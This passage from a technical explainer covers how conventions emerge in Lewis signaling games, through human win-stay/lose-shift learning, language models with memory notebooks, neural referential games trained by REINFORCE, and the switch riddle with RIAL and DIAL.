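| 8 | Box 3 | C | 3 (win) | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The pair now has a signaling system. Both switches were lucky, because the speaker could have picked card A and the listener could have picked box 2, and then the search would have gone on.

Rounds 2 and 4 determine who switches first. The speaker counts losses by box, and the listener counts them by card. Each win on box 2 resets the listener's count for card B but not the speaker's count for box 3. The listener therefore keeps the response that works for box 2, and the speaker switches to a different card for box 3, which always loses. The counts lead the players to change the failing part of the code, although neither has worked out who was at fault.

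### Why plain win-stay/lose-shift can go round forever

With two boxes and an inertia of 1 for both players, the pair can get stuck permanently. Suppose the speaker shows A for the left box and B for the right, while the listener opens the right box on A and the left box on B. The prize is in the left box, the speaker shows A, and they lose. The speaker switches to B for the left box, and the listener switches to the left box for A. Now the speaker shows B for both boxes, and the listener opens the left box on either card. They win when the prize is on the left, but the first time it is on the right they lose and both switch again. The speaker then shows B for left and A for right, and the listener opens right on B and left on A, so they again lose every round.

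Of the 16 ways to combine a speaker's rule with a listener's rule, two are signaling systems, and a pair that starts from any of the other 14 never reaches one. To see why, suppose a loss with the prize on the left takes the pair into the system that uses A for left and B for right. The speaker has just switched to A, so it must have shown B in that round. The listener has just changed its response to B from the left box to the right, so it must have opened the left one. But the prize was on the left, so they won that round, and players don't switch after a win. The same argument rules out every other way into a signaling system.

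Inertia removes the obstacle because it lets one player switch while the other does not. A third box also removes it, because a listener who drops one wrong box may switch to another wrong one. *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* (2021) proves that pairs with as many messages as targets reach a signaling system with probability 1, except when there are two targets and both players have an inertia of 1.

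The main idea of the proof is that from any starting point some finite run of luck leads to a signaling system. When the listener's inertia is at least 2, the run goes as follows:

1. One box comes up repeatedly until a player switches and the pair starts winning on it.
2. If two boxes share a card, at least one of them always loses. When a winning box shares its card with a losing one, the two come up in alternation. The wins keep resetting the listener's count for the card while the speaker's count for the losing box rises, until the speaker moves that box to an unused card. If both boxes are losing, one comes up repeatedly until the speaker moves it.
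3. Once every box has its own card, a winning box and a losing box alternate until the listener switches to the correct box for the losing one's card. The pair repeats this for each box that still loses.

A pair in a signaling system never loses, so it stays there. If the pair can reach a signaling system from any state through some run of at most n rounds, and each of these runs has probability at least e, then the chance that the pair is still searching after z × n rounds is at most (1 − e)^z, which shrinks to zero as z grows. The proof doesn't show how quickly it shrinks, and the runs can be very unlikely when there are many targets.

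### Faster than urns, if there are enough messages

*The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* uses simulations to measure how quickly pairs learn. With two targets, pairs at every tested inertia above 1 played almost perfectly after 90 rounds. With ten targets, pairs with an inertia of 8 won just over 90% of the time after 6,000 rounds. Urn learners almost always fail in a game of that size.

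Up to a point, players learn faster with more inertia, meaning that they are slower to give up a choice. The best inertia was about 3 with two targets, 6 with five and 8 with ten. A listener with low inertia abandons a good response to a card when a losing target that shares the card comes up a few times in a row. With more targets, the search takes longer and this happens more often. Too much inertia also hurts, because players hold on to bad choices.

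Pairs with unequal inertia usually did even better. With five targets, a speaker at 5 and a listener at 7 learned faster than two players at 5, two at 6 or two at 7. The reverse, with the speaker at 7 and the listener at 5, came second. Cochran and Barrett's human speakers had slightly more inertia than their listeners, which is the slower of the two arrangements. Three speakers never changed their first choices, and one said afterwards that the strategy was to pick a code and let the listeners learn it.

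The rule works poorly when there are fewer messages than targets. With three targets and two messages, every code loses some rounds, so the players never stop switching, while urn learners settle at the best possible success rate of two thirds. People also had trouble with that game.

The evidence that people follow the rule is good but not conclusive. In the sessions with two targets and two messages where players found a code, simulated players with an inertia of 2 tracked the average human success rate more than eight times as closely as urn learners did. But this comparison leaves out the session where players failed to find one, and Cochran and Barrett concede that urn learners with larger rewards or some punishment would come closer. Speakers who gave up on a message also tended to pick an unused one rather than switch at random, which made pooling less likely.

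### Language models with a notebook

A language model can play the same game without any change to its weights, by reading a record of earlier rounds before it chooses. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of record works best. Both players in each pair were copies of gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The eight objects were each red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In every round, both players saw four of them. The speaker knew which one was the target and sent two or three letters, and the listener picked an object. Random guessing wins a quarter of the time.

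After each of the 200 rounds, both players saw the outcome and the true target. The speaker already knew the target, so it learned only whether the pair had won, while the listener could use the target to correct itself after a loss. The instructions also told the speaker to use a consistent message for each object and different messages for different objects, so the pair did not have to discover that a good code has these properties.

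All five memory designs showed each player its last 20 rounds, and four added something to that. The researchers ran each design three times with 27 possible messages:

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Success rate in rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|
| Public table of which messages had won for which objects, compiled by the software | 0.827 |
| Nothing | 0.660 |
| Private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 0.653 |
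| Private list of ten slots, with one edit per round | 0.527 |
| The same list plus a short note on general rules | 0.460 |

The public table worked best because the software gave both players the same record, so they didn't have to work out each other's rule. The lists did worst. They accumulated old entries that contradicted newer ones, and the note on general rules soon filled with reminders that repeated the instructions.

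When the pair had 25 messages, each made of two letters from an alphabet of five, the private notebook did best among the private designs. Pairs with the notebook won 0.867 of the last 50 rounds on average, compared with 0.747 for pairs that had only the last 20 rounds. The three notebook runs had similar results, with a standard deviation of 0.023. Their codes still fell short of a signaling system because, on average, a third of the objects shared their usual message with another object. The listener could often tell these objects apart anyway, since only four objects were on the table.

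With only eight messages, one for each object, the notebook lost its advantage, and both designs averaged a success rate of 0.542 over eight runs. In some runs the players won about two thirds or more of their late rounds, while in the others they got stuck well below the success rates that pairs reached with more messages. Talebirad and colleagues found that players rarely recovered if two objects came to share a message early on, because both players had to change together. The urn learners faced the same trap, and spare messages helped in both cases.

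The notebook also introduced a new kind of failure, in which some speakers kept reassigning the same message to different objects. This made the listener's experience useless and lowered the success rate late in the game. Talebirad and colleagues suggest telling the speaker to treat established messages as fixed, but they did not test this. A milder version would be inertia, where the speaker changes a message only after several losses.

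These results come from one small model, and most settings had a single run. A pair can also win more through memory of past targets than through a shared code. In a follow-up, *Memory Is Communication* (2026), Talebirad, Redman and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 31B and had the target repeat from one round to the next with a set probability. They recorded the shortest message length, using a three-letter alphabet, at which a pair won at least 85% of its last ten rounds. This length fell from an average of 2.67 letters when targets were never deliberately repeated to one letter when they repeated 95% of the time. A single letter allows only three messages for eight objects, so those listeners were probably winning partly by expecting the target to repeat.

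### A code without any success signal

In the laboratory games and the language-model games, the speaker learned at least whether the team had won. Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, built a model without even that feedback. They argue that feedback cannot explain how the first conventions arose, because a listener who can show what it understood, for example by pointing, can already communicate. This objection is strong against pointing but weaker against rewards from the environment. If two hunters coordinate badly and the prey escapes, both find out without either telling the other.

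Their model describes a population of agents who meet in random pairs. Before the speaker sends anything, both agents have expectations about what the topic might be, and these overlap because the agents share a situation. An interaction works as follows:

1. The speaker picks a topic according to its own expectations and sends one of the signals it remembers for that topic, favoring those with the strongest memories.
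2. The listener combines its own expectations with its memory of how signals go with topics, and picks an interpretation.
3. The listener assumes the interpretation is correct and stores the signal under that topic. Older memories for the topic fade a little.

Some of these interpretations are wrong, and the listener stores them anyway. A code still forms in a large, well-connected population if

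λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V))

Here λ is the rate at which memories fade, and α is the strength of a built-in expectation that any signal might be used for any topic. C measures how much the likely topics change from one meeting to the next. It is 0 if every meeting offers the same range of topics and 1 if each has a single obvious topic. A measures how closely the speaker's and listener's expectations agree, and V measures how much agents differ in their use of signals.

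If all agents behave identically, V is 0 and the right-hand side becomes C(A − 1). This can't be positive because A is at most 1, so no code forms. If V is 0.5, the agreement A must exceed 1/3. With full agreement and C at 0.05, the right-hand side is then about 0.017. In one of Blythe and Fisch's simulations, λ was 0.01 and α was 0.05, which gives 0.0005 on the left, so these values would meet the condition by a wide margin.

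When agents learn from each other, a signal that is slightly ahead by chance gets further ahead if the agents differ in how often they use it. Suppose two agents have two signals for one topic, and one agent uses signal X 80% of the time while the other uses it 60% of the time. Learning from each other pulls both toward 70%, with a strength proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current rate of using X. This is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.24 for the second, so the second agent moves up by more than the first moves down, and the average use of X rises above 70%.

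With feedback, the population in the same model starts to build a code from scratch only if there are fewer than 1/(λα) topics, or 2,000 with the values above. With more topics, almost every early guess fails, and associations fade before they can spread. Without feedback, the condition for starting a code doesn't depend on the number of topics. Blythe and Fisch conclude that feedback can hinder a population that is starting a language, though this conclusion depends on a learning rule that weakens old memories after a failure.

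Spike and colleagues require that the listener get some information about what the speaker meant. In the model, this information comes from shared expectations about the situation instead of from the success signal. In Lewis's game with eight closed boxes, every box is equally likely to hold the prize in every round, and the listener has no hint of which one does. C and A are both zero, so the condition fails and the players have to learn from their wins and losses.

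## Neural networks that describe and pick out images

Players in a Lewis game with a few boxes can keep a separate habit for each box. This is impractical with a million photographs, because the speaker would have to learn a message for each new picture from scratch. A neural network computes its message from the picture, using the same adjustable numbers (its weights) for all pictures. A round played with one photograph of a dog therefore also changes the network's messages for pictures of other dogs.

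In the usual experiment, the speaker sees a target image and writes a message of several symbols. The listener reads the message and picks one image from a set of candidates that includes the target. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, ran this game with messages of ten symbols from an alphabet of twenty, and tested speaker-listener pairs with up to 4,096 candidates. The speaker's only feedback was whether the listener had picked the right image.

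### How a win changes the speaker

Speakers in these games usually learn by REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let π(m | x) be the probability that the speaker sends message m for image x, and let w(m, x) be the average reward the team gets when it does. The speaker's expected reward for the image is

J = Σₘ π(m | x) · w(m, x)

The speaker can raise J by moving its weights a little in the direction ∇J, the gradient, which is the direction in which J grows fastest. Its weights affect only π, so

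∇J = Σₘ ∇π(m | x) · w(m, x)

Nobody can compute this sum directly. It runs over about ten trillion possible messages, and the speaker doesn't know w. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and a sum weighted by π is just an average over the messages that the speaker actually sends:

∇J = E[R · ∇log π(m | x)]

Here E is the average over many rounds and R is the reward in one round. The speaker can therefore send one message, see the result, and make that message more likely by an amount proportional to R. A single step may be wrong, but on average the steps lead toward more wins. The listener's weights don't appear in the formula, so the speaker needs only the result from the listener, whereas a speaker with a gradient channel also needs the listener's error signal.

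In this form, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the speaker learns nothing from a lost round, just like a simple urn learner. Researchers usually subtract a baseline b, the reward they expect, so that the speaker moves by R − b. This doesn't change the average step. The probabilities of all messages always add up to 1, so

E[b · ∇log π(m | x)] = b · Σₘ ∇π(m | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The baseline changes how noisy the speaker's updates are. If the listener ignores a symbol in the message, learning does not push the speaker toward or away from that symbol on average, but each round still pushes it one way or the other. The variance of these pushes is proportional to the average of (R − b)², where R is the reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and b is the baseline. If the team wins with probability p, this average is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with a baseline of p. At a 20% success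 rate, the baseline lowers it only from 0.20 to 0.16. At 90%, it falls from 0.90 to 0.09, because the reward for a win is then only 0.1 above the baseline and barely changes the speaker.

A simple baseline is the average reward in the current batch, the group of rounds a network processes before each update. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) used this baseline in *Emergent Communication*. Vital and colleagues instead trained a second output of the speaker, called a critic, to predict the reward.

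### The same credit for all ten symbols

The speaker writes its message one symbol at a time, so the probability of the message is the product of ten probabilities and its logarithm is a sum of ten terms:

∇J = E[(R − b) · Σₜ ∇log π(mₜ | x, m₁ … mₜ₋₁)]

The same factor, R − b, multiplies all ten terms. Suppose that a win earns a reward of +1 and a loss −1, as in the game of Vital and colleagues, and that the team wins 60% of its rounds, so the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose also that the listener uses only the first two of the ten symbols, and that one choice of first symbol raises the win rate for this image to 75%.

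| | That first symbol | A symbol in places 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit after a win | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Credit after a loss | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Average credit over many rounds | 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 1.2 = +0.3 | 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0 |

The speaker can tell a useful symbol from a useless one only over many rounds. The useless symbol appears in winning and losing messages in the usual proportion, so its credits cancel out. The useful symbol's credit averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so the speaker has to send it about 33 times before the average is two standard errors above zero.

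Longer messages make the speaker's updates noisier because the same weights produce every symbol. In a ten-symbol message, each symbol contributes to the update, and at the start of training, when the listener can't interpret any messages, all ten contributions are noise. If they are equally variable, their variances add up to ten times that of a single symbol, and the typical error in the update is about 3.2 times as large. Averaging over large batches reduces this error. Rita and colleagues updated their speaker on 1,024 messages at a time, which makes the typical error 32 times smaller than with one message.

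The critic can also remove some of the credit that symbols get for wins they did little to cause. In the version Vital and colleagues use, it makes a new prediction before each symbol, based on the image and the symbols so far. If the first two symbols make a win almost certain, the prediction might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and after a win the remaining symbols receive a credit of 0.1 instead of 0.8. But the critic learns to predict from the same wins and losses, so it can't do this at the start of training, when the noise is worst.

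### Entropy bonuses and slow-moving copies

REINFORCE teaches the speaker only about messages that it sends. Suppose it picks one symbol with probability 0.99 and the other nineteen share the rest. Any particular rival then comes up once in about 1,900 rounds, and the speaker may never find out that it works better. To keep the speaker trying alternatives, researchers add an entropy bonus to its reward, which is a small weight times

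H = −Σ π log π

where the sum runs over the symbols it could choose next. H is 0 if the speaker always picks the same symbol and about 3.0 if it picks evenly among twenty. Vital and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.0001, so it could add at most 0.0003 per symbol to a game that pays +1 or −1. Rita and colleagues used 0.01. A small bonus like this matters most when several symbols win about equally often.

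A drawback of the bonus is that a speaker can also collect it by using two messages for the same thing. In the three-box trap of Barrett's urn learners, the speaker used two cards for box 1, which left no separate card for box 3.

A second device slows the speaker down. The listener learns to read the messages it has been getting, and if the speaker changes its code abruptly, much of what the listener has learned becomes useless. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), found that training quickly became unstable as they made the Lewis game larger, and they fixed this by penalizing sudden changes. Vital and colleagues do the same by keeping a second, slow-moving copy of the speaker. After each update, the copy moves 1% of the way toward the speaker's current weights, so it would need about 69 updates to close half the gap to a speaker that stood still.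 The speaker then pays a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its own choices π and those of the copy π̄:

D(π ‖ π̄) = Σ π log(π / π̄)

The penalty is zero if the two agree. It keeps one partner steady enough for the other to adapt, as inertia does for the human players in Cochran and Barrett.

### From five candidates to a thousand

In the early experiments of Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, both agents learned by REINFORCE from wins alone. A win paid 1 and a loss 0. The objects were 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and sofas, each described by a list of 573 yes-or-no attributes. The listener had to choose among five, so guessing at random would have won 20% of the rounds. The researchers trained pairs on 363 of the concepts, with an alphabet of 100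 symbols:

| Longest message allowed | Different messages in use | Success in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 31 | 92.0% |
| 5 symbols | 293 | 98.2% |
| 10 symbols | 355 | 98.5% |

The pairs in the first row pooled heavily, with almost twelve concepts to a message, but this is hard to tell from their success rate. If all the messages covered equally many concepts, then in 89% of rounds none of the four wrong candidates would share its message with the target, and with lucky guesses in the other rounds the pair would win about 94% of all rounds. A pair that wins this often has little reason to improve its code. The pairs also had plenty of messages available, since two symbols from an alphabet of 100 allow ten thousand. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that ambiguous codes are much easier to find than precise ones and work well enough that pairs get stuck with them.

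A pair can also win rounds without communicating much. When the researchers chose candidates that tend to appear together in real scenes, such as a goat with a sheep and a cow, listeners soon won up to 40% of rounds by picking at random among the candidates that went together. They then took longer to learn to use the messages.

In a second study, the agents saw raw images of simple shapes and had to learn both to see and to communicate from the win or loss alone. With twenty candidate images, they succeeded 93.7% of the time and used 1,068 messages for 3,000 images. With two candidates, they succeeded 93.2% of the time using only 13 messages. In some runs, the agents never learned.

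Chaabouni and colleagues extended the game to large collections of photographs, far more candidates, and populations of agents. Their speaker still learned from the outcome, but after every round their listener found out which image was correct.

### Telling the listener the right image

Vital and colleagues asked what happens if the listener, too, learns only whether the team won. They used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures of animals and objects. Both agents received each picture through a network that other researchers had already trained, so they didn't have to learn to process images from scratch. The researchers compared a supervised listener, which is told the right image as in Chaabouni and colleagues' set-up, with an outcome-only listener that learns by REINFORCE. The speaker's network was the same in both cases.

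They trained each kind of pair with 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates, ten times each from different random starting weights. They then tested the pairs on new photographs with 1,024 and 4,096 candidates:

| Candidates in training | Supervised listener, 1,024 in test | Outcome-only listener, 1,024 in test | Supervised listener, 4,096 in test | Outcome-only listener, 4,096 in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
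| 16 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The outcome-only listener beat the supervised one in every row, at both test sizes, although it had less to learn from. But it learned more slowly. The supervised pairs passed 80% within the first 50,000 of 750,000 training steps, while the outcome-only pairs took longer to start improving.

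The outcome-only listener starts slowly because its average learning step is small while it rarely wins. Let ρ be the probability that the listener gives to the right image. The supervised listener moves along ∇log ρ in every round. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the outcome-only listener moves along ∇log ρ only when it wins, which happens with probability ρ, so its average step is ρ · ∇log ρ. (Rewards of +1 and −1 double this step, and a baseline doesn't change it.) This step has the same direction as the supervised one, but with 1,024 candidates and an untrained listener, it is about a thousandth as long.

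Later in training, the difference may help. The supervised listener pushes up the score of the right image by an amount proportional to 1 − ρ, so its updates are largest on images that it gets badly wrong. The outcome-only listener pushes in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ), which is largest for images that it gets right half the time, where a small improvement wins the most extra rounds. Vital and colleagues give a different explanation, that the critic's training also improves the listener, but they tested neither explanation.

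The comparison can't show that less feedback is better, because the two setups also differed in other ways. The supervised listener scores each candidate by cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, while the outcome-only listener uses a dot product, which also depends on their magnitudes. Rita and colleagues tried both with a supervised listener and found that the dot product gave better results and more stable training. Their supervised dot-product listener won 0.96 of rounds on ImageNet with 1,000 candidates, and 0.98 with training stopped at the best point. Their alphabet had ten symbols instead of twenty, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a better supervised listener could close much of the gap. The outcome-only listener also had a critic and an entropy bonus. A clean test would keep the scoring and the critic the same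 and change only what the listener learns after each round.

The advantage seems to lie partly in the messages. Vital and colleagues froze the trained speakers, added random noise to the pictures, and trained a new supervised listener for each speaker in the same way. With 4,096 candidates, the new listeners won 88% of rounds with speakers from outcome-only pairs and 58% with speakers from supervised pairs. But neither kind of speaker conveyed much about what was in the picture. When a new listener had to name the object's category from the message alone, it was right 14% of the time with either kind of speaker. That is far above chance for a thousand categories, but low for messages that can pick one photograph out of thousands.

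### Redundancy against noise that the speaker can't see

Vital and colleagues also tested a version with a faulty channel. Each symbol has a fixed probability, the noise level, of turning into a blank before it reaches the listener. The listener sees the blanks, but the speaker is never told about them and sees only whether the team won.

The speaker can still learn to protect its messages from noise. Suppose each symbol has an independent 50% chance of going blank, and the listener needs one piece of information to find the image. If one symbol carries that information, it arrives in 50% of rounds. If two symbols carry it, it arrives in 75%, because it is lost only when both go blank. With three, it arrives in 87.5%. REINFORCE raises the probability of messages that win more often, so over many rounds the speaker comes to repeat information, even though it gets no feedback on why those messages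 win.

There was enough room for this. On average, five of the ten symbols survive a noise level of 50%, and five symbols from an alphabet of twenty allow 3.2 million messages, more than the number of pictures in the collection. Pairs that had trained with this noise and with 1,024 candidates did as well without noise as pairs that had never met it:

| Noise level in test | Trained without noise, supervised listener | Trained without noise, outcome-only listener | Trained with 50% noise, outcome-only listener |
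|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

With 4,096 candidates to choose from, pairs trained with noise still won about 75% of rounds when the researchers blanked out exactly five symbols. Pairs trained without noise fell to that level after losing a single symbol, so nearly every symbol in their messages carried new information.

The noise makes learning harder, because even a perfect message can lead to a loss. With full noise from the start, the speaker's choices began to settle only after 120,000 steps. When the researchers raised the noise gradually from zero, the choices began to settle after 50,000 steps. The final success rate was the same either way.

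### Ambiguous messages and misread messages

Rita and colleagues found a way to measure separately how much of a pair's failure comes from ambiguous messages and how much from misreading clear ones. Let ρ(x | m) be the probability that the listener gives to the right object x after reading message m, and let the loss for both agents be −log ρ(x | m), averaged over rounds. For any speaker there is a best possible listener, which uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each object is given the message. If ρ* stands for its probabilities, then

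−log ρ = −log ρ* + log(ρ* / ρ)

and averaging over objects and messages gives

loss = H(X | M) + E[D(ρ* ‖ ρ)]

The term H(X | M) is the information loss, the uncertainty about the object that even the best listener would have after reading the message. It is zero if every message refers to one object. The other term is the co-adaptation loss, the KL divergence between the best listener and the actual one. It is zero if the actual listener interprets the messages as well as possible.

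Two codes from the box games show the difference. In one, each of two boxes has its own card, but the listener opens the wrong box 90% of the time. In the other, Barrett's three-box trap, boxes 2 and 3 share a card, and the listener opens box 2 about 62% of the time when it sees that card.

| Code | Information loss | Co-adaptation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, listener reads the cards the wrong way round | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
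| Three boxes, two of which share a card | 0.67 bits | 0.03 bits |

In the two-box code the messages are perfectly clear, while in the trap the listener can do almost nothing to help. The split doesn't show which agent is at fault, because it measures the listener against whatever code the speaker uses, and in the two-box game the speaker could just as well have swapped its cards. The agents also can't calculate the two losses from the results of their games. Rita and colleagues estimated them by freezing the speaker and training an extra listener on its messages until that listener stopped improving.

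They then followed both losses during training. Each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects, but the pairs trained on only 4,000. The information loss soon fell to nearly zero, even for new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the listener was memorizing what the messages meant for the 4,000 objects instead of learning how the speaker's code worked.

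This also damaged the code, because the speaker adapts to whatever the listener understands. The researchers then restarted the listener after every update of the speaker, and trained it only until it stopped improving on objects kept out of its training. A fresh listener that learned the resulting code recovered 95% of the attributes of new objects on average, compared with 58% under ordinary training. Restarting the listener each time takes a lot of computation. Applying standard methods against memorizing to the listener brought the figure to 87%, while applying one of them to the speaker raised it only to 62%.

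With photographs, stopping the listener early helped more when there was less data. It raised success from 0.96 to 0.98 on all of ImageNet and from 0.51 to 0.64 on a hundredth of it. Supervised listeners learn fast, so they may also memorize fast, which could be another reason they fell behind in the comparison by Vital and colleagues.

The speaker should still learn to be understood by the listener. When Rita and colleagues trained it on the information loss alone, it did about 15 points worse on new objects than when they trained it on both goals.

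Rita and colleagues also describe a mismatch in games where the listener learns from the right answer and the speaker learns from wins. Suppose a message means one object 60% of the time and another 40%. A listener trained on right answers learns to assign them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and if it picks at random in those proportions, it wins 52% of the time. A listener trained only to win always picks the more likely object and wins 60% of the time. The speaker's reward therefore depends on a listener with a slightly different goal. Rita and colleagues call the extra term this adds to the speaker's loss the alignment bias and leave its size to future work. The term disappears once every message refers to a single object.

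### Rewarding the speaker with the listener's confidence

Rita and colleagues gave the speaker a reward of log ρ(x | m), which is the listener's loss with the sign reversed, instead of a reward that depends only on whether the game was won. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) also uses the listener's loss with the sign reversed as the speaker's reward.

Rewarding the speaker with the log of the probability that the listener gives to the right image removes much of the noise. Suppose a better message raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.01. The log reward immediately rises from −6.9 to −4.6. A speaker that sees only wins and losses would still lose 99 rounds out of 100 with the better message, and would need hundreds of rounds to detect the improvement. The log reward helps most at the start, when wins are rare.

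The log reward can also change which message is best. Suppose that after message A, the listener gives the right image a probability of 0.9 in half the rounds and 0.1 in the rest, depending on the other candidates, while after message B it always gives 0.45. If the listener picks in proportion to these probabilities, A wins 50% of rounds and B 45%. But the average log reward is −1.20 for A and −0.80 for B, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. A speaker with this reward learns to avoid messages that sometimes leave the right image with a very low probability, even if it wins fewer rounds as a result.

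A graded reward measures how well the speaker's message worked but doesn't show how to improve it, so the speaker still needs REINFORCE, and all ten symbols still get the same credit. Like the gradient, a graded reward requires access to the listener's internals, although two people playing the game could at least ask each other how sure they were.

### Replies from the listener

The listener can also reply before the round ends. Vital and colleagues describe such a game from Mitja Nikolaus's *Emergent Communication with Conversational Repair*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The channel is noisy, and the listener answers each symbol with a binary symbol, such as a yes or a no. The speaker can use the answer when choosing its next symbol.

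If the listener sends a one-bit reply after each symbol of a ten-symbol message, the replies can carry up to ten bits in total, compared with at most one bit from the outcome. They also let the speaker compensate for a lost symbol during the message, whereas the speaker in the game of Vital and colleagues has to add redundancy in advance. But if the replies have no fixed meaning at the start, the agents must also learn a code for them from the same wins and losses. Vital and colleagues object that a reply after every symbol carries very little information and is unlike human conversation, where people take turns.

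### Listeners that copy the speaker's words

Toquebiau and colleagues have the listener learn from the message itself, which it already receives. Their agents take turns as speaker and listener and use the same weights for both roles. After each round, the listener corrects its reading of the speaker's symbol, one of 100, and becomes more likely to use that symbol when its turn comes to name the object. The listener imitates the speaker in this way after losses as well as wins.

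Imitation turns a round into a lesson in speaking. An agent that learns to speak by REINFORCE finds out only whether the word it tried has worked, whereas an agent that copies its partner sees which of the 100 words the partner would use. The researchers trained groups of ten agents for two million rounds, with and without imitation. They measured agreement as the probability that two agents use the same word for the same object in the same scene:

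| Images | Success with imitation | Success without | Agreement with imitation | Agreement without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 99.1% | 99.5% | 93.2% | 76.5% |
| Named objects in photographs | 99.6% | 99.1% | 94.1% | 53.8% |
| Celebrity faces | 97.4% | 98.6% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Everyday scenes | 96.5% | 97.9% | 81.9% | 66.5% |

Imitation made little difference to success and slightly lowered it in three of the four games. It mainly made the agents use the same words. Agents without imitation won just as often while agreeing less on which words to use, so they must have learned to understand words they didn't use themselves.

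Switching between speaking and listening mattered more than imitation. When half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, agreement on the faces fell to 13.8% and success to 88.5%. Adding imitation raised agreement only to 18.9%. The listeners had learned a separate language for each speaker, and the speakers never heard one another. When agents swap roles, they reuse words they learned as listeners when they speak.

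A common code is also easier for newcomers to learn. After groups of 100 agents had learned to name colors, the researchers added a new agent that only listened. It needed about 10,000 rounds to reach 95% success if the group had learned without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 if imitation had been strong.

Unlike speakers that send long messages, the speaker here learns without a baseline, and the agents update their weights after every round. Larger batches made the agents perform worse, probably because they then updated less often and played many rounds in a row with the same partner. They can learn from noisy updates partly because each message is a single symbol, so they don't have to work out which part of the message earned the reward. With ten symbols, a listener that copied the whole message would copy the useless symbols along with the useful ones.

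## The switch riddle and sending the listener's error back to the speaker

If the listener is a neural network, the speaker can learn from the listener's error gradient instead of from the outcome alone. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compares the two approaches on the switch riddle.

A warden puts one hundred prisoners in separate cells. Every day he picks one at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on and can flip the switch. He can also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. If he is right, they all go free, and if he is wrong, they all die. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but after that the light is their only way to communicate.

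### The riddle as a learning task

Foerster and colleagues gave the riddle to groups of three or four neural networks, which had to find a plan by trial and error. Each day, the agent in the room sees the light, sets it for the next visitor, and either makes the announcement or does nothing. The game lasts at most six days with three prisoners and ten days with four. All agents receive +1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if nobody makes one. There is no other reward, so an agent that sets the light badly on day 2 may see the effect only on day 6, mixed with the effects of everyone else's choices.

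Three prisoners can solve the riddle with one light. From the second day on, "off" can mean that one prisoner has been in the room and "on" that two have. A prisoner entering for the first time turns the light on if it is off. If it is already on, that prisoner must be the third and makes the announcement.

Even this plan wins only 74% of games, because in the other 26% the warden fails to pick at least one prisoner in six days. Foerster and colleagues therefore report scores as a share of what agents could earn if they saw everything. Prisoners can also do fairly well without the light. If whoever is in the room on the last day always makes the announcement, the average reward is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, or 65% of the best possible. In an earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), the agents needed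 about 3,500 games to beat this last-day plan and pull ahead of agents whose switch did nothing.

A complete plan specifies what an agent does after every possible history of visits and lights. With four prisoners, a single agent has 4^88,572 such plans, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

### RIAL: the message as an ordinary action

In the first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), an agent learns which message to send in the same way as it learns which action to take:

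1. The agent's network estimates how much reward will follow each available action and each available message. These estimates are called Q-values. The network carries a memory from one day to the next.
2. The agent picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, except that 5% of the time it picks at random.
3. Training compares the estimate for the chosen message with the reward that followed plus the agent's best estimate for the next step, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

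Let Q(o, m) be the estimate for message m after observation o, r the reward, and Q′ the highest estimate at the next step. The error is

δ = r + Q′ − Q(o, m)

and the speaker's weights θ move in proportion to

δ · ∂Q(o, m)/∂θ

The listener affects this formula only through the reward and what the speaker observes later. If the speaker sends a useful message and the listener misreads it, δ is negative and the speaker's estimate for that message falls. REINFORCE has the same problem, although it learns probabilities and RIAL learns values.

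### DIAL: the message as a number

In the second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the speaker sends a real number during training and a single bit afterwards:

1. The speaker's network produces a number x.
2. The channel adds random noise n and squeezes the result between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, so that the listener reads m̂ = logistic(x + n).
3. The listener chooses its action, and training computes the listener's error δ_L in the same way as in RIAL.
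4. The calculation continues backwards from this error through the listener's network to m̂, and from there into the speaker's network.
5. After training, the speaker sends 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The part of the speaker that writes messages now moves in proportion to

δ_L · ∂Q_L/∂m̂ · ∂m̂/∂x · ∂x/∂θ

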